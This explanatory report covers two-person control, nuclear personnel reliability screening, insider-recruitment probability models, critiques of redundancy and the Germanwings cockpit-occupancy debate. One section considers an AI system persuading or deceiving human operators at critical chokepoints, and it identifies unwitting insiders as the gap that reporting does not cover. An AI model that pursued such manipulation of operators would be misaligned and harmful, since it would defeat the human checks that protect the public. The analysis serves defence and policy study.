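# Two-Person Control and Personnel Reliability Programs for Critical Human Operators

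## How two-person control and reliability screening work in nuclear forces

Two-person control is a rule that no one may reach or act on a critical asset without a second authorised person who can recognise a wrong act. Banks apply it to vaults, governments to cipher keys, and the United States to its nuclear weapons. In the nuclear forces it works alongside the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), the US military's system for certifying, monitoring and removing people with nuclear weapons duties. The PRP checks that both the person doing the work and the person watching are fit for the job.

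The danger in both cases is the insider, a person with authorised access who uses it to cause harm, whether willingly, under coercion or because they were deceived. This includes a loyal officer who obeys a forged order. Fences and guards do little to stop insiders, whose work takes them past both. Insiders matter most at a chokepoint, a post where a human must act before a critical physical process can go ahead, such as that of a missile officer with a launch key. Power grids, water systems and chemical plants also have chokepoints, which raises the question of whether a capable AI system could persuade, deceive or pay the people there. Nuclear forces publish unusually detailed rules for such posts, which makes them a good example for studying what people under these controls must do.

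### The launch crew

The Minuteman III is the land-based missile of the US nuclear force. Two officers per shift work in each underground launch control centre, some distance from the silos. Crews in several centres together monitor the missiles of one squadron.

A launch order reaches the crew as a coded message. The crew checks it against an authenticator, a secret code shared in advance that proves an order is real, regardless of who appears to have given it. The authenticators are sealed in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock, so neither can read the codes alone. The officers open the safe together and compare the code in the message with the sealed code. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023, amended December 2024) requires both officers to authenticate the order before the crew sends any command to enable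 or launch a missile.

The two officers must then turn their keys together. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes key switches set too far apart for one person to reach both in the time allowed, and gives as an example the Titan II, a missile the Air Force has since retired. The distance prevents an officer from launching alone after overpowering a colleague or waiting for the colleague to fall asleep.

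The two officers in a launch centre cannot carry out an ordinary missile launch alone. A second crew, in another centre, must also verify the order and turn its own keys. The U.S. Air Force requires that at least two centres in a squadron be able to monitor every missile and inhibit it, which means to cancel a launch command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start to inhibit it at once. If only one centre has sent a launch command, a timer holds the missile for at least thirty minutes, which gives another crew time to notice and cancel the command.

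The Air Force relies on that outer check enough to impose extra rules when it is lost. In peacetime, when only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, its crew must clear the launch codes from its equipment and keep only the code that cancels a launch. Both officers must stay awake. On high alert, the Air Force may return launch codes to a lone centre, but it then staffs the centre with two full crews (four officers), and both crews must authenticate the order.

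One officer at a time may sleep on duty. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act in specific conditions, including when the authenticator container is unlocked with authenticators present, when someone may have compromised the codes, when the blast door is unsecured, and when a visitor is in the room. For the rest of the shift, protection comes more from locks and numbered seals than from the officers watching each other. A two-person team must inspect the seals on the launch panels and related equipment at every crew changeover, or every 24 hours if the crew has not changed. If a component's seals are missing or look doubtful, two people must guard it continuously until someone restores them.

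These controls do not check the President's judgement. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) restates that the President is the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons. Authentication can show the crew that an order came from the proper source, but not that the order is sane.

### Why the second person must understand the work

Far more people move, repair, test or guard nuclear weapons than serve on alert crews. The basic control for this work is the no-lone zone, an area where nobody may be alone with the protected asset. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction, since replaced, required each nuclear unit to identify its no-lone zones and staff them with teams certified under the PRP. At least two authorised people had to be present in a zone for any operation or task.

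Current U.S. Air Force missile rules require at least two authorised people to attend any operation with a nuclear weapon. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task and must know the safety and security requirements that apply to it. Without that knowledge, a guard posted beside a missile technician could testify afterwards that the technician was there, but could not tell whether the technician had just reconnected a cable that should be capped, and so could not object in time.

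In addition to the ordinary pair who watch the work as it happens, the Air Force requires a separate two-person team to inspect the finished work before certain tests. In one such test, a simulated electronic launch, crews send launch commands to real silos that technicians have made safe beforehand. Nobody who prepared the silo may serve on the team that makes this "last-look" inspection, so the inspectors have no mistakes of their own to defend. They physically confirm that the technicians disconnected and capped the first stage's ignition cable, pinned the arming devices and removed the guidance set's battery. If anyone goes back into the launch tube afterwards, the inspection starts again.

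A team member with the skill to recognise an unauthorised act could also help carry one out, and several rules limit that risk. No individual or courier team may hold, at one time, a combination of codes and devices that would reveal what is needed to launch. Anyone who has had access to the current code values needs an escort inside a launch centre. The Department of Defense also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Department of Energy's label for information on how someone might bypass a weapon's protections and cause a deliberate unauthorised detonation. The bar prevents anyone, however trustworthy, from having both that information and access to a weapon.

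*Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, sorts these measures into two kinds. Engineered controls are hardware or software that make it hard for one person to act alone, like the safe with two locks. Human controls are procedures that depend mainly on people carrying them out. Most of the maintenance rules are human controls, so they work to the extent that the second person looks, understands and is willing to speak up. The military tries to ensure this mainly through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP).

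### The Personnel Reliability Program

The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in May 2022) governs the program and makes the commander responsible for it. A designated certifying official judges each person. A more senior reviewing official oversees the system and must screen and certify the certifying official before that official can judge others.

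The military first classes each PRP position as critical or controlled, depending mostly on whether the holder has both access and technical knowledge. Missile crew members and technicians who could cause an unauthorised launch are in critical positions. Crane operators and escorts are in controlled positions because they come close to weapons but don't know how they work. Clerks and cooks in the same unit need no certification. Critical positions also include those whose holders could impair parts of the command system that are nearly single points of failure.

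A candidate then goes through the following checks:

- **Background investigation.** A critical position requires eligibility for Top Secret information and a controlled one for Secret, normally on an investigation closed within the past five years. Reinvestigation follows every five years. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations.
- **Medical records.** A medical officer trained for the purpose reads the candidate's health history, adds an examination where the records are thin, and decides which facts bear on reliability. The officer advises; the certifying official decides.
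- **Personnel file.** The certifying official reviews it in detail, together with whatever else is known locally about the candidate's conduct.
- **Interview.** The certifying official conducts it in person, and may not fold it into a routine briefing for new arrivals. The candidate hears what the standards are and learns of the duty to report problems, both their own and their colleagues'.
- **Drug test and proficiency.** The candidate must also show the potential to do the technical work.

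If the official is satisfied, he or she certifies the person in writing. When a post must be filled before the investigation is finished, the official may grant interim certification based on an older or lower-level clearance. A special mark on entry lists and badges identifies people with interim status. In one of the few rules that link screening to two-person control, the Department of Defense allows only one member of a two-person team to have interim status.

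After certification, members undergo continuous evaluation of their records, finances and behaviour. Certifying officials must observe their people often. Members agree to let officials review information about their lives on and off duty, including police records, mental health records and credit reports. After a period without observation, such as a reservist's months in a civilian job, the official must make up for the gap with measures like a fresh interview, a drug test or a call to the employer. Everyone in the program must report any behaviour or circumstance, in themselves or others, that may affect reliability. The program relies heavily on colleagues because they may notice changes that do not appear in records, such as a man starting to talk strangely on night shifts.

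The manual gives officials nine groups of factors to consider: personal conduct, mental and emotional disorders, finances, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. Finances include unpaid debts and unexplained affluence, and personal conduct includes concealed behaviour that would expose someone to blackmail. Each group has mitigating conditions, such as a debt having arisen from a medical emergency. The final decision is an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person.

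An official who doubts a person's reliability can suspend or decertify them. Suspension takes the person off nuclear duties without starting a case for removal. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it, three months at a time, to a total of one year. Decertification removes the person from PRP duties after a finding of unreliability. The certifying official has fifteen working days to give the reasons in writing, the reviewing official examines every case, and an approved decision stays on the person's permanent record. Decertification is mandatory for some findings, including drug trafficking, a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder, loss of the security clearance, and any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. It is also mandatory when the certifying official loses confidence in the person. This last ground is important because it lets an official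 remove someone over a well-founded concern, without proof of an offence. A decertified person can be reinstated only with approval from the head of the service or agency. After alcohol use disorder, reinstatement also requires intensive treatment and a year of strict aftercare.

### The rules in force in 2026

The core of this system has changed little in recent years. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now uses), runs to July 2026 and still shows the 2015 manual with its 2022 amendment. A companion list, *DoW Issuances*, shows the 2016 version of the parent instruction on personnel reliability, last changed in 2019. The recent changes are in the services' own rules and in the wider policy on weapon safety.

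Changes in 2024 and 2025 adjusted the program's timing and paperwork but not what it screens for. In April 2024 the U.S. Air Force replaced its supplement to the manual with *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), whose stated aim was to simplify the process and let certifying officials decide more efficiently. The new supplement also covers the Space Force and requires military members of the program to take a drug test every calendar year. Six months later a Pentagon memorandum revised the testing policy, and the Department of the Navy (2025) put it into effect in July 2025. Navy and Marine candidates now need a drug test within the 120 days before first certification, up from 30, and military members must take one at least once each fiscal year. A positive result leads to suspension during an investigation, and confirmed unlawful use permanently ends the person's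 eligibility.

The larger revision came in December 2024, when the Pentagon reissued its policy on nuclear weapon "surety", the official term for safety, security and control. The policy sets four standards. The first is that a weapon in an accident must not produce a nuclear yield. The second prohibits deliberate launch or release without authority, and the third prohibits inadvertent launch or release. The fourth covers unauthorised access or action "by physical or digital means". The instruction also includes cybersecurity, supply chains and "emerging and disruptive technology" in the assessment of threats. Under the instruction, changes to the standards take effect only after the Pentagon and the services have published the rules that implement them. In July 2026 the Department of War still listed the 2014 edition of the implementing safety manual, last changed in 2021, so the older rules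 appear to still apply on this point.

The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility that an event occurs, with no absolute assurance that it will not. The rules therefore do not guarantee that the events they are meant to prevent will never happen.

### Origins, and the threat in view

Pedersen traces the origins of two-person control to the protection of financial assets and to institutions that wanted to limit their liability. A familiar example still in use is the safe deposit box, which opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. An early attempt to get around such controls was the Great Gold Robbery of 1855, in which railway employees helped a gang copy the keys to double-locked safes of bullion on a train out of London.

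Nuclear forces adopted two-person control under the pressures of the Cold War, and about 1960 engineers added the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon that prevents anyone without the code from setting it off. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates these locks to the early 1960s, when the United States was deploying weapons forward with its NATO allies. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. Two-person control fails if soldiers overrun a storage site or everyone there agrees to misuse a weapon, because no honest second person remains to object. The lock still protects the weapon in these cases because the code is kept elsewhere.

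These measures show that their designers were mainly worried about two dangers, an unstable individual and seizure by force. The Air Force's stated purpose for the two-person rule, which Wellerstein quotes, is that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act" on a weapon. Most of the nine PRP factors also describe a person in visible trouble, through drink, drugs, illness, crime or indiscipline. The guards, the coded locks and the care over who holds which codes protect against seizure. The controls make sense against both dangers because colleagues tend to notice a breakdown, which rarely happens to two people in the same week, and an armed raid is hard to miss.

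A patient recruiter with money poses a different kind of threat. The manual addresses it by listing debt, sudden wealth and exposure to blackmail. But the recruiter can take his time choosing among people who have already passed the screening, and the person he approaches may show none of the signs that a breakdown produces. He can also start with someone outside the pair. Pedersen describes the 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. Another employee, working with the robbers, gave them a key to the front door, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards. The robbers doused both guards with a flammable liquid, got the combination, and left with three tons of gold.

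## The case that layered human controls hold

The officials and engineers who rely on these controls argue that even a patient recruiter needs more than one person to say yes, and that anyone he approaches may report him. Whoever he recruits must then carry out the act in person, beside a colleague who understands the work. Screening has also removed many of the people who would have been easiest to bribe or blackmail.

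### What a recruiter has to get past

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear weapons, calls the two-person rule the "most important aspect of procedural security." The rule at least doubles the work of anyone trying to recruit insiders. Pedersen describes an early version that applied to the coded locks on US weapons. To change a code, one man set the first half and another set the second, so bribing either of them would yield only half a code. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule. Bunn adds that a larger guard force also helps when one of the guards is a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one turncoat among twenty should make little difference. He concedes that no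 public data show how a guard force's effectiveness changes with its size.

Civil nuclear operators follow similar reasoning. In a 2020 guide, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises them to divide areas, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to finish a malicious act. An insider who tries anyway will probably have to step outside his normal job, where others may notice. The agency expects that a stealthy insider might risk setting off an alarm but would probably stop if someone was likely to identify him. Unlike an alarm, a colleague in the same room can do that. The risk of being identified is a much weaker deterrent to someone prepared to use violence.

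The need for physical presence is a further obstacle, and it is built into US warheads. Each one contains two "stronglinks", switches that keep electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon until they receive a particular pattern of pulses. One stronglink opens only for a pattern that shows human intent. Designers are not allowed to store that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. Missile and submarine crews also need a launch code, which comes from outside the crew once the President has authorised it, so a recruiter who had won over a whole crew would still lack the code. The IAEA says operators of civil plants should not allow remote access to critical systems, such as those relevant to safety.

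If these measures work as intended, nobody can do the job remotely. Whoever does it must pass the entry checks and have a reason to be there, usually with a partner. A recruiter therefore depends on a fairly small group of people who have all been screened and know they must report anything odd.

### The record on unauthorised use

Nobody is known to have launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, reviewed the public record for the first seventy years of the nuclear age and found no accidental detonation and no unauthorised, accidental or mistaken launch. No such event has come to light since.

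The same review found no known close calls involving unauthorised launch, though it found several caused by accidents and others caused by false warnings. In a 1961 bomber crash in North Carolina, a single switch kept a hydrogen bomb from detonating. In 1979, operators mistook a training tape for a Soviet attack. Rowan quotes a former Air Force chief of staff who put the chance of a missile launch without the President's authorisation "as close to zero as anything I can imagine".

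Defenders can fairly point out that two-person control and the PRP are meant to prevent the category of incident with the cleanest record. The submarine force offers some support for this argument. According to *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), the US Navy added coded control devices to its Trident missiles only in the late 1990s, after an independent review recommended improvements. Before that, the force presumably relied more on its crews and procedures, and no unauthorised launch occurred.

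Still, the absence of unauthorised launches cannot alone rule out a yearly risk as high as 3.7 percent. At that rate, eighty years in a row without one would still happen about one time in twenty. Most official risk assessments are classified. In a passage published by the National Security Archive, a group that obtains declassified records, a US weapons laboratory wrote that the risks of unintended detonations "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

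*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and gives much of the credit for avoiding it to luck and to individuals who used their own judgement, often against protocol. Most of these incidents were false alarms or international crises rather than attempts by rogue crews, so they are weak evidence about whether two-person control can stop an insider. If anything, they suggest that people in these posts lean towards caution. The 2007 flight of a B-52 from North Dakota to Louisiana, carrying six nuclear-armed cruise missiles without its crew's knowledge, is harder to reconcile with the claim that layered controls hold. Nobody meant any harm, but teams at both bases broke the rules, and for over 36 hours the missiles were unguarded and unaccounted for.

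The biggest gap in the record is how many times anyone has tried to corrupt an operator. If no skilled recruiter has ever tried to bribe a launch crew, eighty years without an incident are weak evidence of what would happen if one did.

### The recruiter's problem in numbers

A simple model shows why defenders expect such a recruiter to fail. Suppose each person he approaches accepts with probability a, reports him with probability r, and otherwise ignores the approach. An ignored approach changes nothing, and he moves on to the next person. Only acceptances and reports matter, and the chance that the next one is an acceptance is a/(a + r). If he needs k recruits, he must get k acceptances before the first report. The chance of that is:

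(a/(a + r))^k

If 5 percent of the people a recruiter approaches accept and 30 percent report him, he has a 14 percent chance of getting one recruit before someone reports him, and about a 2 percent chance of getting two. If only 2 percent report him, his chance of getting two rises to about 51 percent. The table keeps the acceptance rate at 5 percent and varies the rest.

| Reporting rate | One recruit | Two recruits | Three recruits | Four recruits |
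|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 33% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 2% | 71% | 51% | 36% | 26% |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements. They do show that adding people to a control works well when reporting is common and poorly when it is rare. A recruiter who needs four people at a 2 percent reporting rate has better odds than one who needs two people at 10 percent. (Four is the number of officers in the two Minuteman crews whose keys an ordinary launch requires, although they would still need the code.)

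The result depends only on the ratio of a to r, so halving the acceptance rate helps as much as doubling the reporting rate. If screening cuts acceptance from 5 to 2.5 percent while 30 percent still report, the chance of recruiting two people falls from 2 percent to 0.6 percent.

The model makes three assumptions, and each of them can fail:

- **People decide independently.** If two colleagues share a grievance, or the first recruit can vouch for the offer, the second may be much easier to win.
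- **The pool is large.** At a 30 percent reporting rate, it takes about six approaches on average to get two responses of either kind, but at 2 percent it takes about 29. A small unit may not have that many people in the right posts. The two recruits must also end up on the same team at the same time, which the formula leaves out. Both points favour the defenders.
- **One report ends the attempt.** This is true only if security staff act on it. If they follow up half of all reports, a 30 percent reporting rate works like 15 percent, and the recruiter's chance of getting two people triples to about 6 percent.

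Security staff do sometimes fail to act. Camp and Williams's *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation* describes Glenn Michael Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union. His former wife reported him in 1982, but investigators did not take her seriously, and he kept spying for about three more years before he defected.

The model also assumes that the recruiter makes the first move. Camp and Williams compared ten espionage cases with seven cases of theft or sabotage at nuclear and radiological sites, and found that most of the spies had volunteered. A recruiter runs no risk of being reported by a volunteer. If he starts with a volunteer, he needs to recruit only one more person, and his chance of success in the worked example rises from 2 percent to 14 percent.

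### How defenders try to keep reporting high

Defenders work hard to raise the reporting rate because so much depends on it. The PRP makes reporting a duty. For civil plants, the IAEA recommends teaching all staff and contractors about insider threats and how they can help reduce them. The training should encourage people to tell security managers about possible intimidation, including threats to their families. The agency also suggests that operators offer help to employees with financial, medical or psychological problems. This gives someone in debt an alternative to the recruiter's money, and perhaps a reason to trust the employer enough to disclose something embarrassing.

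The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at US defence contractors, has run a campaign with the slogan "Your Work is Their Target". It urges companies to scrutinise unsolicited contacts and encourage employees to report them. The tactics it warns about include offering experts paid consulting work, which can look innocent at first.

People do use the reporting channel. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the agency received more than 32,000 reports of suspicious contacts in one year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. It also recorded 5.4 million completed security courses. The reporting rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people were approached and kept quiet, and these figures don't show how a missile crew would behave.

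The evidence from nuclear sites is less encouraging. Camp and Williams found no strong reporting culture in any of their seven nuclear cases. In two of them, people at the site knew what was going on and said nothing. At one Russian plant, where a group was stealing isotopes, workers excused their colleagues by saying there was no other way to make money. In two other cases, staff did not report warning signs such as drunkenness at work.

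A defender could object that these seven cases are a skewed sample. All of them involve an insider who got as far as acting, so the list would omit any attempt that ended early because someone reported it. The cases also concern whether workers report their colleagues, which differs slightly from whether people report an approach made to them. Among the ten espionage cases, three had a strong reporting culture, and two of those three ended well for the investigators. The objection is reasonable, but it only weakens the evidence that reporting is low and does not establish that reporting is high.

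Threats can also suppress reporting in people who would never take a bribe. Pedersen describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, in which criminals took relatives of two bank officials hostage. Both men went to work the next day and let the robbers in after closing time. A 30 percent reporting rate measured in response to offers of money would not have helped predict what those two men would do.

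### Why the same logic would apply to an AI

An AI system trying to cause harm at a nuclear site would face the same obstacles as a human recruiter, and it also cannot turn a key, reconnect a cable or enter a code at a weapon. A human gang that fails to bribe the guards can still break in, as the Brink's-Mat robbers did with help from one employee. An AI would have to recruit people for the break-in too, and each extra person might report the plot.

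On this view, the recruiter's formula applies whoever makes the approach. A more persuasive recruiter raises the acceptance rate, but reporting still limits the chance of success. If an AI doubled acceptance from 5 to 10 percent and 30 percent of people still reported the approach, its chance of getting two recruits would rise from 2 to about 6 percent. As long as 30 percent reliably report and security staff act on those reports, the chance cannot exceed 49 percent, even if everyone else accepts.

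The argument is much weaker if the AI can lower the reporting rate. People report an approach only when they recognise it as one, and someone who thinks he is helping a friend or following a genuine order sees nothing to report. The IAEA calls a person an adversary exploits this way an unwitting insider. The formula does not cover unwitting insiders, because they never knowingly accept anything. Whether AI systems can persuade or deceive well enough to exploit this gap is a separate question, and the defenders' case is so far based on how humans recruit.

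The argument from physical presence also depends on the equipment having no remote access. Warhead designers have made sure that a person must enter the signal. At a power station or water plant, someone would have to check whether the equipment can be reached remotely.

Berghofer argues that nuclear states must keep reviewing their safeguards as technology changes. She names AI as one of the pressures, mainly because states are building it into the systems that command nuclear forces. The United States finished its second full review of these safeguards shortly before the change of administration in January 2025. By that October, the new administration had not publicly commented on the review.

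## The case that a second person can add false confidence

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a nuclear site less secure. He was responding to the rush to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but his reasoning applies to anyone whose job is to back up or watch someone else. It challenges the claim by defenders of two-person control that each added person is one more obstacle for someone trying to recruit an insider.

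Engineers call this kind of backup "redundancy". Farnam Street's web article *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* gives the example of a car with two brake circuits. If each fails one time in ten, multiplying the odds suggests that both fail one time in a hundred. Sagan gave three reasons this multiplication can mislead: common-mode failure, shirking and overcompensation.

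### How a backup can backfire

A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables every component at once. Farnam Street reprints Sagan's example of the number of engines on a jet. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed for illustration that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines. If failures are rare, a plane with two engines is then about 20 percent less likely to crash than a plane with one, while a plane with three is about 20 percent more likely to crash than a plane with one. A second engine stops reducing the risk of a crash once more than half of all engine failures disable the other engine too. Boeing made a similar calculation before giving its 777 two engines.

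In correlated compromise, both people fail from a shared cause, such as one recruiter or one false order. An extra person can also add risk if he could do harm alone. Each extra guard adds a possible way in for attackers because a guard who changes sides can let them in, whereas a missile officer who does so cannot launch anything with one key. Maintenance work falls somewhere between, because a second technician can watch the first but is also one more person within reach of the weapon.

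Backups can accidentally interfere with what they protect. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a post on Arms Control Wonk, Geoff Forden retells a case from one of Sagan's books. The US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the loss for a Soviet attack.

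People can shirk in a way that redundant brake circuits can't, because someone who knows that a colleague will also check may check less carefully. In *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, Sagan argued that nobody double-checked the six nuclear-armed missiles flown to Louisiana by mistake in 2007 because everyone assumed someone else would. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but this is a guess, since nobody ran the same review with fewer people. If shirking is common, it would help a human or AI recruiter who deceives one member of a pair, because the other may assume that the first has already checked the story.

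Norman also says that conscientious staff defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open locked doors with waste baskets. In a two-person team, the equivalent would be both people signing for a check that only one of them made.

Overcompensation means taking more risk because people feel protected. Sagan cites research finding that childproof aspirin caps led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened and disabled both seals in a rocket joint. The second seal was meant to hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of this backup.

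Others explain the launch decision differently. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch on time, and Diane Vaughan argued that well-meaning managers had followed flawed rules about acceptable risk. Whichever explanation is right, the two seals failed from the same cause, so Challenger is also an example of common-mode failure.

The PRP allows one interim-certified member per team. Officials openly accept a little more risk in that person because they are counting on the other member.

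### Trust in one's own people

A decade later, Sagan and one of his critics studied how organisations come to trust their staff too much. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) contrasts casinos and diamond mines, which assume that employees may steal, with intelligence agencies and many nuclear organisations, which regard their staff as a carefully screened elite. In the second group, stressing loyalty helps morale, but managers who hear often enough that their people are loyal may conclude that insiders are a problem for other organisations. They may also assume that an employee they like is trustworthy.

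The assassination of Indira Gandhi shows how two colluding insiders can defeat a large guard force. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After a series of death threats, officials added security staff at her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Some officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two Sikh guards conspired to kill her, and did so on October 31. Beant Singh was a long-standing bodyguard and her favourite, while Satwant Singh was a recent addition. If only one of them had planned the attack, the other might have stopped him.

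Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The figure comes from *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), which drew on 62 reported incidents, so it represents about 25 cases at most. It also needs to be compared with guards' share of the people who had access to the valuables. If that share was 40 percent, guards stole about as often as anyone else. Still, the figure makes it hard to treat guards purely as part of the defence. Bunn and Sagan add that loyal staff can become insiders under threat, as in the Northern Bank robbery, and that organisations can miss even obvious warning signs.

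Sagan still sees some value in the controls. In *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, his research centre at Stanford, he credits rigorous reliability programs for the small number of serious insider cases in the US nuclear industry.

### The dispute over two people in the cockpit

Aviation regulators have changed their minds twice about whether a second person helps. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until he was alone in the cockpit, locked the door and crashed the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*. The French investigation report, BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, found that he had set the autopilot to descend and ignored requests to open the door, and that he had practised the settings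 while alone on the preceding flight. The door was designed to keep attackers out, so nobody could break in, and the captain could no longer act as a check on the co-pilot.

Before the Germanwings crash, some airlines sent a cabin crew member into the cockpit whenever a pilot stepped out. Two days after the crash, Euronews (2015) reported that Germanwings' owner, Lufthansa, did not require this. The next day, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2015), recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures.

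Many pilots objected to a compulsory second person on the flight deck. The European Cockpit Association's position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) complained that the measure was not based on a thorough assessment of threats and risks. The investigators' final report on the Germanwings crash, released in March 2016, did not recommend the measure, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). The report instead called for help for pilots who might hide a medical problem for fear of losing their licence.

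EASA also ran a survey, which drew 3,784 responses, 86 percent of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, the agency analysed a weighted group of 268 responses. In EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016), 165 of these respondents disagreed that the recommended measures were effective and appropriate, 81 agreed and 22 had no opinion. Among respondents who saw new risks in the procedure, the most common complaint was that it harmed security. Others mentioned distraction and the extra workload for cabin crew. The most popular alternative was better medical and psychological checks, together with peer support.

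The Flight Safety Foundation reported that EASA changed its advice in July 2016, saying that airlines should assess the risks and could then decide whether to keep the rule. The survey was weak evidence for that change because it collected opinions, many from people who would be watched under the rule, and EASA warned that the answers might not represent the industry.

Ten years later, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued in May, reversed the agency's position and again recommended two authorised people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach. It cites experience in countries that require this, such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that adopted it voluntarily. EASA concluded that any new risks did not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out of the cockpit. The recommendation is still not binding, and an airline can opt out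 if it shows that other measures are equally safe.

EASA's stated aim this time is mainly to protect against a pilot falling ill while alone. The second person can be a cabin crew member with just over a year's experience at the airline. Their duties include working the door and raising the alarm in an emergency, but not checking what the pilot does with the autopilot. Because they may not recognise a wrong act, the cockpit rule falls short of two-person control as nuclear forces practise it. On Flight 9525, though, someone willing to open the door might have prevented the crash.

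### The replies to Sagan

In his 2004 reply to Sagan's article, Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance. He added reasons why larger forces might perform worse, including overtime, hasty hiring with thinner background checks, and pressure to hold down pay. But he argued that these problems show only that managers must think carefully about how many guards they need. They do not show that extra guards fail to help, and Sagan had not claimed that they did. Extra staff can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some US plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule.

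Bunn then showed how much depends on the assumed strength of shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard costs everyone 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder versions in which each addition leaves everyone with 85 or 95 percent of their previous effectiveness. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, then n guards with effectiveness e succeed with probability:

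1 − (1 − e)^n

| Guards | Each addition costs 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

For two-person control, the first two rows matter most, and the second person helps in every column. A pair would do worse than one person alone only if shirking cut each person's effectiveness from 75 percent to below 50 percent. The false confidence comes from overestimating how much the second person adds. A manager who assumes that neither person slackens will expect the pair to miss about 6 percent of threats, but on Sagan's assumption it misses 16 percent.

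In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas by simulating a site whose managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. The results supported common-mode failure and shirking, but not overcompensation, as causes of trouble. An earlier conference version of the model started with eight guards at a site that needed ten. Hiring closed the gap when the model had no side effects. But when infiltration became more likely as the guard force outgrew its supervisors, security improved at first, then fell before reaching the target, and further hiring made it worse.

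Shirking alone wasted guards but did not make the policy backfire. Under the assumed figures, a site would need about 17 guards to do the work of ten. Shirking did make infiltration more damaging, because managers hired more people to make up for it. Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire either, but it used up the safety margin because managers responded to better security by taking on more risky facilities.

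So only common-mode failure made extra guards counterproductive by itself, a narrower result than "two of three hypotheses supported" might suggest. The simulation also uses assumed figures, such as a 55 percent minimum for each guard's effectiveness, however large the force. It can show what follows from Sagan's ideas but not how often real sites have these problems. Its practical lesson is that supervision should grow with the guard force. In a nuclear unit, that would mean adding certifying officials as the number of certified people rises.

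### What evidence would settle it

Bunn suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage, to see how performance changes with the size of the guard force. He cautioned that guards know when a test is under way, which probably reduces shirking, and that they are unlikely to look hard for shirking in their own ranks. He therefore wanted independent teams to design the exercises.

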